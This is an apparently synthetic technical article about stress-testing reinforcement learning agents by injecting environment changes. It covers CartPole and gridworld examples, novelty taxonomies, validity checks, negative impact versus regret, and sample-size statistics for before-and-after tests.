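# Stress-testing reinforcement learning agents by changing their environment

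## Background: trained agents, changed environments and the safety envelope

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a board game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards actions that earn more reward. Developers usually train and evaluate an agent in the same version of its environment. In a stress test, the tester changes the rules, physics or objects around a trained agent, called the agent under test, and records how the changes affect its score and safety.

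### The vocabulary, with CartPole as the example

CartPole is a small balancing task. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent tries to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right along a track. These two pushes are the agent's *actions*. The *state* of the environment consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the version in the Gymnasium software library, the agent earns a *reward* of 1 for every time step. One attempt, called an *episode*, starts with each of the four state numbers set randomly between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

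A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. To say how good a policy is, add up the rewards in an episode and average over all the luck involved, in the starting state, in the environment and in the policy's own choices. This average is the expected score:

J(π, e) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here e is the environment and T is the step at which the episode ends. In CartPole, J is the expected number of steps the agent lasts, up to a maximum of 500. The Farama Foundation lists 475 as the threshold for a good score. Testers estimate J by running many episodes and averaging the results.

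The letter e covers much that the agent never sees. The source code of MTEnv, another library with a CartPole task, sets gravity at 9.8, the cart's mass at 1.0, the pole's mass at 0.1, half the pole's length at 0.5 and the force of a push at 10. None of these constants is among the four numbers in the state. If a tester doubles the pole's length, then by the equation of motion in Algorithms Books' *Cart Pole*, a pole starting from rest picks up angular speed half as fast for the same tilt and the same push, so it falls more slowly and a push rights it more slowly. A policy that depends only on the current state still gives the same push for the same four numbers. It is hard to tell from the equation whether that still works, so the tester has to run the policy with the longer pole.

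### An agent that ran into lava

In a well-known early demonstration from November 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of tiny worlds for testing agents for unsafe behaviour, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a lake of lava. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step loses one point, and the episode lasts at most 100 steps. Stepping into the lava brings a negative reward and ends the episode. During training, the shortest route ran right beside the lava (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*).

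The researchers trained two then-recent algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Then they moved the edge of the lava by one cell, across the old route. In the new layout, Rainbow averaged a score of −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

These agents had probably learned a route rather than how to avoid lava. They trained on only one layout, where a policy that ignores the lava and follows the right path earns exactly as much reward as one that looks where the lava is. Leike and colleagues name two kinds of policy that could have worked after the change: one that senses the lava and steers around it, and one that keeps as far from the lava as the training layout allows. Nothing in training favoured the sensing policy, and the cautious one takes extra steps. The researchers deliberately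 withheld other layouts, because the new one would have been familiar to an agent trained on many of them.

Agents newer than Rainbow and A2C can be brittle too. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained four agents to steer a simulated robot to a goal past hazards, then held each policy fixed and ran it for 10,000 episodes per condition. They counted an episode as a failure if the agent missed the task or exceeded a safety budget. The best of the four failed in 2.9% of episodes under the original conditions. With random noise of 10% of the full range in both its sensor readings and actions, it failed in 68%. These were small networks, with one training run per algorithm, so the exact figures are weak evidence about other agents. But they show that a standard training method can still produce a policy that scores well but has very little margin for noise.

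### Novelty, injection and negative impact

A *novelty* is a change to an environment's rules, dynamics, objects or starting conditions that the agent was not trained for. Some authors call it an environment transformation. In CartPole, a tester could end the episode at 6 degrees of tilt instead of 12 (a rule), weaken gravity (dynamics), put an obstacle on the track (an object), or start the pole further from upright (a starting condition). The last change takes one line of code in Gymnasium, which lets the user widen the range of starting values. Whether a change is a novelty depends on the agent's training. A two-metre pole is a novelty for an agent that has only balanced a one-metre pole, but not for one that trained on every length from half a metre to three metres.

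*Injection* means introducing a novelty at a chosen point without telling the agent. The tester might change the pole's length between episodes 50 and 51. The agent still receives four numbers in the same format, and the only sign of the change is that the pole moves differently.

How an agent can respond to a change in its environment depends on its type. A *frozen agent* keeps the same policy throughout the test, while an *adaptive agent* may detect the novelty and alter its behaviour as the test goes on. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) report in *Introduction to open-world AI* that some agents with no means of adapting still performed well, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that resisting change is too modest a goal, and that a fully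 developed system should get better at handling disruption by experiencing it, as an immune system does.

The *negative impact* of a novelty is the agent's expected score in the original environment e minus its expected score in the changed environment e′:

negative impact = J(π, e) − J(π, e′)

If a CartPole agent lasts 500 steps on average with the normal pole and 180 with a longer one, the negative impact of the longer pole on that agent is 320. A value below zero means the change made the task easier. For a frozen agent, the impact is a single number, which the tester can estimate to any precision by running enough episodes. An adaptive agent's score may recover over time, so the number means little unless the tester also states how many episodes it covers.

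### A low score is different from a safety violation

Negative impact is based only on score, and an agent can lose score without doing anything dangerous, so safety has to be defined separately. *SafeAdapt* (2026) starts from a set of unsafe states, in which a safety violation is under way. GS and colleagues add up a safety cost over the episode and count a violation when the total exceeds a budget.

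CartPole shows that an agent's score doesn't measure its safety. Suppose someone stands by the track, 1.5 units from the centre, and the tester declares every cart position beyond that point unsafe. An agent that balances the pole for 500 steps while drifting out to 2 units gets a perfect score but commits a violation. If another agent stays near the centre and drops the pole after 20 steps, it scores very badly without committing one. Similarly, in the lava world, an agent that bumps into a wall for the whole episode scores −100, which is worse than either algorithm's average, even though it never touches the lava.

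One of GS and colleagues' agents, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot, failed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%, before any changes were made. In an older experiment, changing the environment produced the same gap between task performance and safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a learned policy for a version of the cart-pole task was perfectly safe in the original environment. When the researchers lengthened the episode, the policy still earned a good reward, but its probability of staying safe fell to essentially zero.

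Task failures and safety failures can move in opposite directions, so a tester who tracks only safety can record an improvement while the agent fails its task more often. GS and colleagues also tested a simulated car that, without noise, never failed its task but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. Sensor noise at 5% of the readings' range raised task failures to 70% but lowered safety failures to 14.6%.

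### The safety envelope

The *safety envelope* is the set of conditions in which an agent stays above a stated performance threshold and within stated safety limits. In symbols, for a set E of conditions that the tester has chosen to consider:

envelope(π) = { e in E : J(π, e) ≥ J_min and V(π, e) ≤ V_max }

V(π, e) is the probability that an episode contains a safety violation. For CartPole, E might be all combinations of pole length and gravity within some range, J_min might be 475 steps, and V_max might be 1%, with a violation defined as the cart moving more than 1.5 units from the center. The envelope is then a region on a chart of pole length against gravity.

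This literature has no single standard definition of "safety envelope", so readers need to check what each author means. GS and colleagues use "Operational Design Domain" for the region in which a policy passes. Their "certification envelope" is the whole range of noise they apply, including the parts where the policy fails. A reader who mistook the certification envelope for a safety envelope would count conditions in which the agent fails as safe.

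A safety envelope is usable only if it is reported with its thresholds and the set E, because whether an agent passes depends on the thresholds as much as on the agent. GS and colleagues accept a policy only if they can be confident that it fails in no more than 5% of episodes. One of their car agents failed in 4.6% of episodes under the original conditions, but the upper confidence bound on its true failure rate was 5.1%, so it did not pass even without added noise. It would have passed with a limit of 6%.

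### Why a high average is not enough

Suppose developers train a CartPole agent on a hundred different pole lengths, all equally common. It lasts 500 steps on 99 of them and 10 steps on the remaining one, so its average is 495.1, above the threshold of 475. If scores run from 0 to 500 and a condition makes up a share p of training, total failure in that condition can lower the average by at most 500p points. For a condition that comes up 1% of the time, that is five points, which is easy to attribute to chance. If a condition never came up in training, as with the shifted lava, p is zero and the average carries no information about it.

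Policies that score equally well in training can also behave very differently in other conditions. Many policies can reach 500 in ordinary CartPole. One might hold the cart near the centre, while another lets it drift towards the edge and avoids failure only because the episode ends before the cart gets there. In GS and colleagues' steering task, the agent with the highest failure rate under the original conditions (12%) had the lowest under heavy noise (38%). The agent with the lowest original failure rate failed in 68% of the noisy episodes.

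Training can make an agent more vulnerable to changes in its environment. Leike and colleagues point out that standard algorithms maximise the score without regard to risk, so they may settle on a policy that is optimal in training but fails after a slight change. For example, an agent will take a route beside lava if it saves two steps. Finding the most harmful condition therefore requires a deliberate search, because sampling more of the training conditions only gives a more precise estimate of the average score.

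### Where the practice came from

Engineers were stress testing long before anyone trained an agent. Aircraft makers test wings beyond the heaviest load they expect in service, and pilots fly within a "flight envelope" of speeds, altitudes and loads. A heavier load is nearly always harder on a wing, so engineers know how to make the test harder, but people testing a learned policy often don't know which changes will do that. In the steering task, increasing the noise in the best agent's actions from 5% to 10% left its failure rate at about 3%, but adding sensor noise as well raised it to 68%.

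Much of the current vocabulary comes from a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA (2019) announced the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) in February 2019, arguing that systems that excelled at chess and Go coped badly with the shifting conditions troops face. Work began that November, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), and finished in 2023. The programme aimed to develop a scientific account of novelty, build agents that could handle it, and test them in several domains, including CartPole, Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds.

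In its 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, DARPA complained that researchers were testing their systems on novelties they had made up themselves. A designer who knows which novelties are coming can prepare the system for them, perhaps without meaning to, and the test then measures that preparation. DARPA therefore paid some teams to write software that generated novelties and others to build the agents. An organisation applying for both jobs had to submit separate proposals and explain how its agent would gain no advantage from its own generator. DARPA also preferred generators with unpredictable output to those that picked from a long list prepared in advance.

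Six evaluation teams and ten agent teams eventually worked on opposite sides of what Holder and colleagues call a firewall. The evaluators hid the novelties and the methods for generating them. In each trial, they introduced a novelty without warning, partway through a run of ordinary episodes. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy made the results hard for peer reviewers to verify, but they still consider the separation essential.

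## Defining and screening the changes to inject

A firewall like SAIL-ON's stops developers from preparing their agents for particular novelties, but the evaluators must still decide which novelties to write. A tester who reports the most harmful change has to say what set it came from, and anyone repeating the test needs to make exactly the same changes. The tester therefore starts by writing down the set of allowed changes, then screens out those that cannot reveal anything about the agent.

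### Changes to the dynamics and changes to the scenarios

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, offer a formal notation for such changes, the Transformation and Simulator Abstraction Language (T-SAL). They split an environment into two parts. The *domain*, d, holds the dynamics: the types of object, the actions agents can take, the events that happen in an instant and the processes that unfold over time. The *scenario generator*, sg, draws the starting state of each episode from probability distributions, and also holds the formula for scoring the agent. A transformation t turns one such pair into another:

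apply(t, d, sg) = (d′, sg′)

An *R-transformation* changes the domain. T-SAL has 30 of these. Ten change which states can exist, for example by adding a type of object. Six change what actions do or when agents can take them, eight change events, and six change continuous processes, such as the fall of the pole in CartPole. A *T-transformation* changes the scenario generator. T-SAL's six T-transformations set particular starting values or defaults, or replace the random generators or the scoring formula. Starting the CartPole pole further from upright is a T-transformation.

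A single novelty often requires a sequence of transformations. In an example from Molineaux and colleagues, an agent has a limited budget for pushing its cart. Three R-transformations add a quantity called the push budget, allow a push only while the budget exceeds the push's force, and subtract that force after each push. A T-transformation then sets the starting budget to 100. If each push has a force of 1, the agent can push 99 times. Another tester could recreate this novelty exactly from these four transformations.

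Changes to the scoring formula need separate treatment. If the tester replaces the formula, the scores before and after are in different units, so the difference between them is no longer a meaningful measure of negative impact.

T-SAL can't describe what an agent can observe, as Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it can't express a robot losing its GPS signal, or the sensor noise that caused most of the damage in GS and colleagues' steering task. Testers who use T-SAL have to add such changes separately.

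### Eight types of novelty

A working group in the SAIL-ON programme sorted novelties into eight types, which a tester can use to check that a set of changes doesn't consist only of, for example, variations on gravity. Molineaux and colleagues illustrate the types with an extended CartPole that has moving blocks, several carts and other agents. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) has one novelty of each type for Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It includes "Air Turbulence", an external agent that pushes passing objects upwards.

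| Type | What changes | CartPole example (Molineaux and colleagues) | Angry Birds example (Gamage and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals | Blocks start at twice the speed | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | Other actors with goals | Other agents push with a different force | A fan blows objects to the right |
| Actions | What other agents do | Agents can transfer a cart's velocity to a block | Air Turbulence pushes harder |
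| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Carts must keep a minimum distance from blocks | The slingshot moves from the left side to the right |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | An agent can switch to a nearby cart | Round wooden objects become magnetic |
| Environments | Conditions across the whole space | A jolt of gravity tilts the poles every 20 time units | Gravity reverses |
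| Goals | The purpose of behaviour | Agents score for lasting without winning or losing | Air Turbulence pushes down instead of up |
| Events | State changes that no agent chooses | A moving anomaly pulls on carts and blocks in motion | A storm starts after the first bird dies |

This list does not rank the types by difficulty, although the working group called it a hierarchy. Gamage and colleagues number interactions and relations in the opposite order from Molineaux and colleagues, so it is safer to compare results by type name than by number.

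The boundaries between types are imprecise. The working group's definitions were loose enough that different teams applied different standards, so Molineaux and colleagues wrote a formal test for each type. These tests don't always match the original intent. For the goals type, the working group mainly meant the aims of other agents, whereas the formal test checks for a new scoring formula. Under the formal tests, reversing Air Turbulence would probably count as a change of action. Molineaux and colleagues also report that the same change can fall under a different type if the environment is described differently. The types are useful for checking coverage, but they are a weak basis for claiming that an agent copes with one type and not another.

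*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler division for small grid worlds with doors, keys and lava. An *object novelty* changes something the agent doesn't control, such as which key opens a door. An *action novelty* changes what the agent's own actions require or do, such as how far it moves in one step. In SAIL-ON's list, however, "actions" means the behaviour of other agents. *NovGrid* also separates changes to a single thing's properties from changes to relationships between things.

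Balloch and colleagues also classify each novelty by its effect on the best solution. A *barrier* makes the best solution longer (the door now needs two keys), a *shortcut* makes it shorter (the door is no longer locked), and a *delta* leaves its length the same (the door needs a different key). The class gives a tester some indication of the likely harm. After a shortcut, for example, a frozen agent that keeps fetching a key for an unlocked door may lose no points, even though it misses an easier route. They keep the reward, the number of actions and the format of the observations fixed, so scores before and after a change stay comparable.

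### New to the environment or new to the agent

Researchers disagree about what makes a change new. For Molineaux and colleagues, a novelty is a difference between two environments, whatever any agent has experienced. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define it relative to an agent's experience. Let H be the record of all the world states the agent has been through, D a measure of how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ a threshold. A state w is then new to the agent if

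min D(h, w) > δ, taking the minimum over all h in H

In words, w differs by more than δ from everything in the record. In their paper on *NovelGym*, a grid world for crafting tasks, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) call novelty "intrinsically agent-relative" and also consider what an agent can perceive and work out. Flipping a room's layout is a novelty for an agent that relies on a memorised map, but may not be for one that steers by measuring its distance to nearby objects.

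The environment-based definition makes tests easy to repeat and compare, because every agent faces the same pair of environments and the tester doesn't need to know how the agents work. Molineaux and colleagues object that, under the experience-based definition, two agents can't face the same novelty unless they have identical histories. Their own definition also lets a program generate novelties automatically, because it can edit an environment without information about any agent. But a test based on this definition doesn't show whether an agent passed only because its training had covered the change.

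The experience-based definition answers that question, but it is harder to apply. Someone has to choose D and δ, and only an observer with access to the full record can tell whether a state is truly new. The definition also affects which results get reported. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a chest appeared that contained every ingredient the task required. Two of the agents, which combined planning with learning, started to adapt only when a planned action failed. The chest caused no failures, so the researchers did not count it as a novelty for these agents and left their results blank. Under the environment-based definition, the researchers would have had to report both agents' results, including whether the agents missed the shortcut.

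Boult and colleagues also object to generated novelties because any set of worlds and transformations that someone can enumerate is a closed world by definition, so it can't cover everything an open world might contain. This is correct, but it matters less for a stress test, whose conclusions apply only to the stated set anyway. A tester can also use both definitions by fixing the changes as pairs of environments, running every agent on all of them, and recording which changes each agent's training had covered.

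### Hand-written libraries

The most direct way to produce changes is to write them one at a time. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a Monopoly simulator built for SAIL-ON, with a library of roughly 45 to 50 novelties for evaluations. Some change an attribute of an existing thing, such as a property's colour or rent. Others add a new entity or class of thing, such as an extra die. Others change the layout of the board, for example by stretching each tax square over five squares. Developers can practise on a public example generator.

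One of their examples shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. A Monopoly player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties on the US board, are the only two of their colour. If the tester gives Boardwalk a colour of its own, a player can build on either one without owning the other. If the tester gives both the same new colour, nothing of substance changes.

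The other libraries are smaller. Balloch and colleagues supply 11 novelties, and their software switches to the changed world at an episode the tester chooses. Goel and colleagues wrote 12 transformations and evaluated agents on five of them. Besides the chest, these were trees that only an axe can break, a trader who deals only from one square away, fences around the trees, and a burning crafting table. Gamage and colleagues combined their eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to get 40 templates. They provide 350 tasks for each template, a total of 14,000.

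Writing changes by hand lets designers guarantee properties that are hard to get otherwise. Gamage and colleagues ensured that every solution to a changed task involves the novelty and that the solution path differs from the one in the matching normal task. As they point out, this makes the novelty trivial to detect, since the agent need only notice that its old solution has stopped working. A hand-written library also contains only changes its designers thought of, and they have to redo most of the work for the next game.

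### Parameter ranges

A tester can instead list the environment's numerical settings and give each one a range, so that every test is a list of numbers. Boult and colleagues describe CartPole this way, adding a steady horizontal force, normally zero, to its usual physical constants. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares fuzzing methods, which generate and mutate many test inputs to provoke failures. A test in that paper is two numbers long for a car climbing out of a valley and 15 for a two-legged robot on rough terrain. For CARLA, a driving simulator, it is 66 numbers long and covers the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles. Changing one number can be enough for a test. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) lengthened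 a simulated walker's thigh from 0.175 to 0.3 metres.

Defining changes as numeric ranges makes the later stages easier, because a search can move through the ranges in small steps and the tester can plot the results. But the tester can't use a range to introduce a new rule or a new kind of object unless someone has already built a parameter for it.

The width of each range matters a great deal. Boult and colleagues tested a near-optimal CartPole agent that looks one step ahead using a fixed model of the normal physics. Reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push force did not hurt its performance, although a neural network that learned by trial and error might do worse with a longer pole. Horizontal force did hurt the agent's performance, and larger forces hurt it more.

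Extreme changes make every policy fail. If the horizontal force exceeds the force of a push, the agent can't counteract it and the pole falls. If the pushes are too weak, they can't overcome gravity, and if they are too strong, a single push tips the pole past its limit. A very wide range of changes therefore includes many tasks that no agent could pass, though a narrow range can give a test that every agent passes.

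### Automatic generation

*Transforming Environments to Evaluate Agent Adaptation* (Dannenhauer, Reifsnyder and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that edits the rules of environments described in PDDL, a language for automated planning. A PDDL description gives each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and its effects, which hold afterwards. The program has 24 operators, each of which makes one kind of edit, such as adding an effect to an action or event, removing a precondition or effect, deleting an action, or creating an event.

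The number of possible edits grows quickly. In PDDL, a condition can be a yes-or-no fact, or a numerical quantity compared with a value using <, > or =, and either can be negated. With F numerical quantities and P facts, the number of conditions is

C = 2 × (3F + P)

To add an effect, the program chooses an action or event, a condition and a numerical value, so the number of possible edits is

(actions + events) × C × values

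A toy domain with four actions, no events, two numerical quantities and six facts has 24 conditions. With 100 possible values, a single operator can produce 4 × 24 × 100 = 9,600 variants of it. By adding up the variants from each operator, Dannenhauer and colleagues calculated that a single edit to Data Network, a domain from the 2018 International Planning Competition, can produce at least 1,570,323 variants. The lower bounds for two other domains, Termes and Snake, were 42,794 and 48,573. Applying a second edit to each variant makes these numbers far larger.

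Many of these variants are useless as tests. For example, adding a type of object that no action or event refers to doesn't change the dynamics. The experiment on Data Network therefore used only single edits that changed what actions or events do, and any new effect had to fit the parameters of the action or event it was attached to. This left 136 novelties.

For each novelty, the researchers created ten problems whose starting states allowed the altered action or event to occur. A planning program then made two plans for each problem, one using the changed rules and one using the originals. The researchers ran both plans under the changed rules and called the novelty relevant if the plans' costs differed on any of the ten problems. Because they had designed these problems to involve the change, they repeated the comparison on the competition's own sample problems.

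All 136 novelties made some difference there, but few did much harm. Compared with the original rules, under which the average cost was 647, a few novelties made the problems trivial, a good number made them easier, many had a small effect, and a few made them slightly harder. The test covered one domain and used a planning program rather than a trained policy, and 136 is less than 0.01% of the lower bound on the number of variants. Still, the result suggests that most random edits to the rules will not be damaging, so a tester who wants damaging ones has to search for them.

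### Relevance, noticeability and controllability

Dannenhauer and colleagues want their generator to keep only changes that an agent could learn from, and they set three conditions. Write J(π, e; s) for policy π's expected score in environment e from starting state s. A change from e to e′ is *relevant* if, for some policy π and some starting state s,

J(π, e; s) ≠ J(π, e′; s)

An extra cart that never touches the agent's own cart would fail this test, because no policy's score depends on it.

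A change is *noticeable* if it can show up in what the agent observes. Call the record of an agent's actions and observations its history. For a small number ε, there must be some policy π and some set T of histories, all of the same length, such that

P(T given π, e′) > 1 − ε and P(T given π, e) < ε

An agent following policy π almost always produces a history in the set T in the changed environment and almost never does in the original. The definition uses whole histories because a single observation may look normal, as when CartPole's gravity changes. An agent could learn nothing from an invisible event that destroyed it immediately.

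A change is *controllable* if some policy π′ does better in the changed environment than π\*, the best policy for the original one:

J(π′, e′) > J(π\*, e′)

The paper's formula uses ≤ where its text uses the word "better". π\* itself would always satisfy the ≤ version, so a tester implementing the condition should use the strict inequality. Dannenhauer and colleagues tested only relevance in their experiment. Every change in Data Network was noticeable anyway, because the agent could observe the whole state.

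These conditions suit adaptive agents better than frozen ones. A frozen agent doesn't use what it notices, so the tester can drop the noticeability condition. The controllability condition can reject good tests. If gravity changes and π\* is still the best policy, as the near-optimal CartPole agent's results suggest can happen, the change isn't controllable and the filter rejects it. But a trained agent that is worse than π\* might fail badly there. The condition can also accept changes that make the task unsolvable. In a strong sideways wind, a policy that always pushes against the wind may last a few steps longer than π\*, but every policy still drops the pole. For a frozen agent, the tester needs to know whether any policy can solve the changed task.

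### Checking that a changed task can be solved

An agent's failure is informative only if success was possible. A *validity check* tests whether a changed environment can still be solved. A CARLA scenario has 66 interacting numbers, which makes checking for hidden conflicts impractical. Kang and colleagues instead use a second policy, trained independently of the agent under test and chosen because it rarely fails on random scenarios. A test case counts as valid only if the second policy completes the task and the agent under test does not.

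A case that passes this check is solvable, because a policy has solved it. But when both policies fail, the task may be impossible or just hard, and the tester discards it either way. Suppose an agent fails 100 changed tasks, of which 30 are impossible, and the second policy solves 50 of the other 70. The tester reports 50 valid failures and discards 20 real ones. Those 20 tasks are probably among the hardest, and if the two policies learned in similar ways, some may expose a weakness that both share. The reported count is therefore a minimum for the number of valid failures.

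Using more policies narrows this blind spot. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Betten, Mazouni and colleagues run a whole set of policies on each case and count it as solvable if at least one passes. They then score its difficulty:

difficulty = 0 if every policy fails, otherwise the share of policies that fail

With five policies, a case that four of them fail scores 0.8, and one that all five fail scores 0. If a sixth policy then solves the second case, that case's score rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. So the hardest cases are still the most at risk of being thrown out. The tester also has to run every policy on every candidate.

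Another approach is to check in advance that the whole set of cases can be solved. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) limits the allowed inputs and verifies that the hardest cases within those limits are solvable. It also provides three "oracle" agents so that others can confirm that failures in CartPole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car are solvable. Checking the hardest cases is enough if the tester knows which ones they are, but this is often unclear for a learned policy. Gamage and colleagues avoid the problem by building each template around a known solution and restricting where the task generator may place objects, so that the solution still works.

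A proof can also show that a task is impossible, as when a horizontal force is stronger than the agent's push. Tasks that nobody has solved or proved impossible are best grouped separately and reported as undecided, since a stronger policy may solve some of them later. If the test has safety limits, the second policy used to check whether a task is solvable has to respect them too. Otherwise, it may solve the task only by doing something the tested agent is not allowed to do.

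The code that decides whether the agent succeeded also needs checking. *RoMA* (2026) describes automatically generated environments for training robots, where each success check must reject the starting state, accept a completed goal and reject examples of failure, such as a half-finished task. In 12.9% of the measurement reports, the check got at least one of these wrong. The same three tests would be useful in stress-testing, because a new rule or object can easily break a success check written for the original game.

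### Why negative impact and regret can disagree

Suppose an agent scores 100 in the original environment. Change A makes the task impossible, so the agent scores 0, and so would any other policy. Change B leaves the task solvable: the agent scores 40, but the best policy would score 95. *Regret* is the best score any policy could get in the changed environment minus the score the agent gets there:

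regret = J\*(e′) − J(π, e′)

Here J\*(e′) is that best score.

| Change | Original score | Score after the change | Best possible score | Negative impact | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 95 | 60 | 55 |

Negative impact ranks A as the worse change, and regret ranks B as worse. The two measures are connected by

negative impact = [J(π, e) − J\*(e′)] + regret

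The term in brackets is the gap between the agent's old score and the best score now available. For A, it accounts for all 100 points lost. For B, it accounts for only 5, and a better policy could have kept the other 55. The term can also be negative. If a shortcut raises the best possible score to 120 and a frozen agent still scores 100, the negative impact is 0 and the regret is 20.

An operator deciding where to deploy the agent needs to know about A, because the agent will be useless in those conditions whatever the cause. A developer trying to improve the agent learns more from B. Without a validity check, a search for the largest negative impact will tend to return changes like A.

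Regret is harder to measure, because the tester rarely knows the best possible score. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a training method that estimates regret as a second agent's score minus the first agent's. The method rewards a program for generating levels where this difference is large, so the program gains nothing from impossible levels, where regret is at most zero.

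The second agent can't beat the best policy, so apart from sampling error this estimate never exceeds the true regret. If the second agent scores 70 under change B, the estimate is 30 instead of 55. If it scores 20, the estimate is −20, and B looks harmless. The validity check has the same weakness, so a tester who ranks changes by estimated regret should run several different policies on each change and use the best score.

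## Measuring how much one change harms an agent

Negative impact and regret are both differences between expected scores, which a tester can only estimate by averaging over a limited number of episodes. Two batches of episodes give slightly different averages even when nothing has changed. The tester therefore needs enough episodes to distinguish the effect of the change from chance, and has to state a margin of error.

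### The before-and-after design

For a frozen agent, the test has five steps:

1. Fix the agent: turn off learning and save the exact policy.
2. Run it for n episodes in the original environment and record every score.
3. Inject the change, and alter nothing else.
4. Run the same policy for n episodes in the changed environment.
5. Report the difference between the two average scores with a confidence interval.

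Turning off learning may not be enough to keep the agent the same. Many agents rescale their inputs using running averages of past observations, and the policy will drift if the software keeps updating those averages. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that changing how often an agent acts, or how many past observations it receives, also changes the system being evaluated. A simple way to check the injection code is to run it with a change that does nothing, such as setting the pole's length to 0.5 when it is already 0.5. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the code has altered something else.

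Let x̄ and ȳ be the average scores before and after the change, and s and s′ the standard deviations of the individual scores. With n independent episodes in each environment, the estimated negative impact and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

(x̄ − ȳ) ± 1.96 × √(s²/n + s′²/n)

Suppose a CartPole agent averages 450 steps before a change and 400 after it, with a standard deviation of 80 both times. With 100 episodes in each environment, the negative impact is 50 ± 22 steps.

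### Running the same seeds before and after

A *random seed* is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of draws. In a paired test, the tester runs each seed once in the original environment and once in the changed one, then averages the differences between the two scores. If a seed gives the pole a difficult start, both scores suffer, and the subtraction removes much of that shared bad luck. With a correlation of ρ between the paired scores, the interval becomes

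(x̄ − ȳ) ± 1.96 × √((s² + s′² − 2ρss′)/n)

If ρ is 0.8 in the CartPole example, pairing narrows the result from 50 ± 22 steps to 50 ± 10. An unpaired test would need 500 episodes in each environment to be as precise. When the two standard deviations are equal, an unpaired test needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many episodes as a paired test for the same precision.

Sharma (2025) measured the benefit in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, using a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy. When the government was trained to raise both output and equality, adding a universal basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by −0.039. The paired interval, from 22 seeds, ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which is too wide to show whether inequality fell. Each seed controlled a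 whole training run, and the correlation ρ ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. It may be quite different for a frozen agent, so it is worth calculating ρ from a pilot batch.

Pairing doesn't help when the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is negative. In a stress test, the change itself can remove the correlation. If a tester adds a third die to Monopoly, each turn uses an extra random number, so after the first roll the same seed no longer gives both games the same rolls and cards. Giving each die, card deck and opponent its own random number generator reduces this problem. Pairing also stops helping when the change makes the agent score zero on every seed, because the scores after the change no longer vary.

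When episodes end in a win or a loss, pairs also show which outcomes changed. Suppose that across 100 seeds, the change turns 20 wins into losses and four losses into wins. The negative impact is 16 percentage points, and the developer can replay the 20 episodes that became losses.

### Choosing the number of episodes

For a win rate p measured over n episodes, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, calculates that a success rate near 50% has a margin of about ±30 points with ten episodes and about ±10 with 100. In an unpaired test, the margin for the difference between two such rates is about 1.4 times as large.

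This formula fails near 0% and 100%, which is where stress tests often end up. If an agent loses ten games out of ten, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. With p̂ as the observed rate and z = 1.96, its endpoints are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies, lists confidence intervals for the success rate over ten trials. The interval is 0% to 28% for no successes, 40% to 89% for seven, and 72% to 100% for ten. The last two overlap, so a fall from ten successes to seven could easily be chance.

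To plan a test, the tester decides on the smallest drop worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p to p′ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent episodes needed in each environment is about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p − p′)²

For a drop from 70% to 60%, this gives 353 episodes, close to the 356 in *Physical AI*. Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many episodes.

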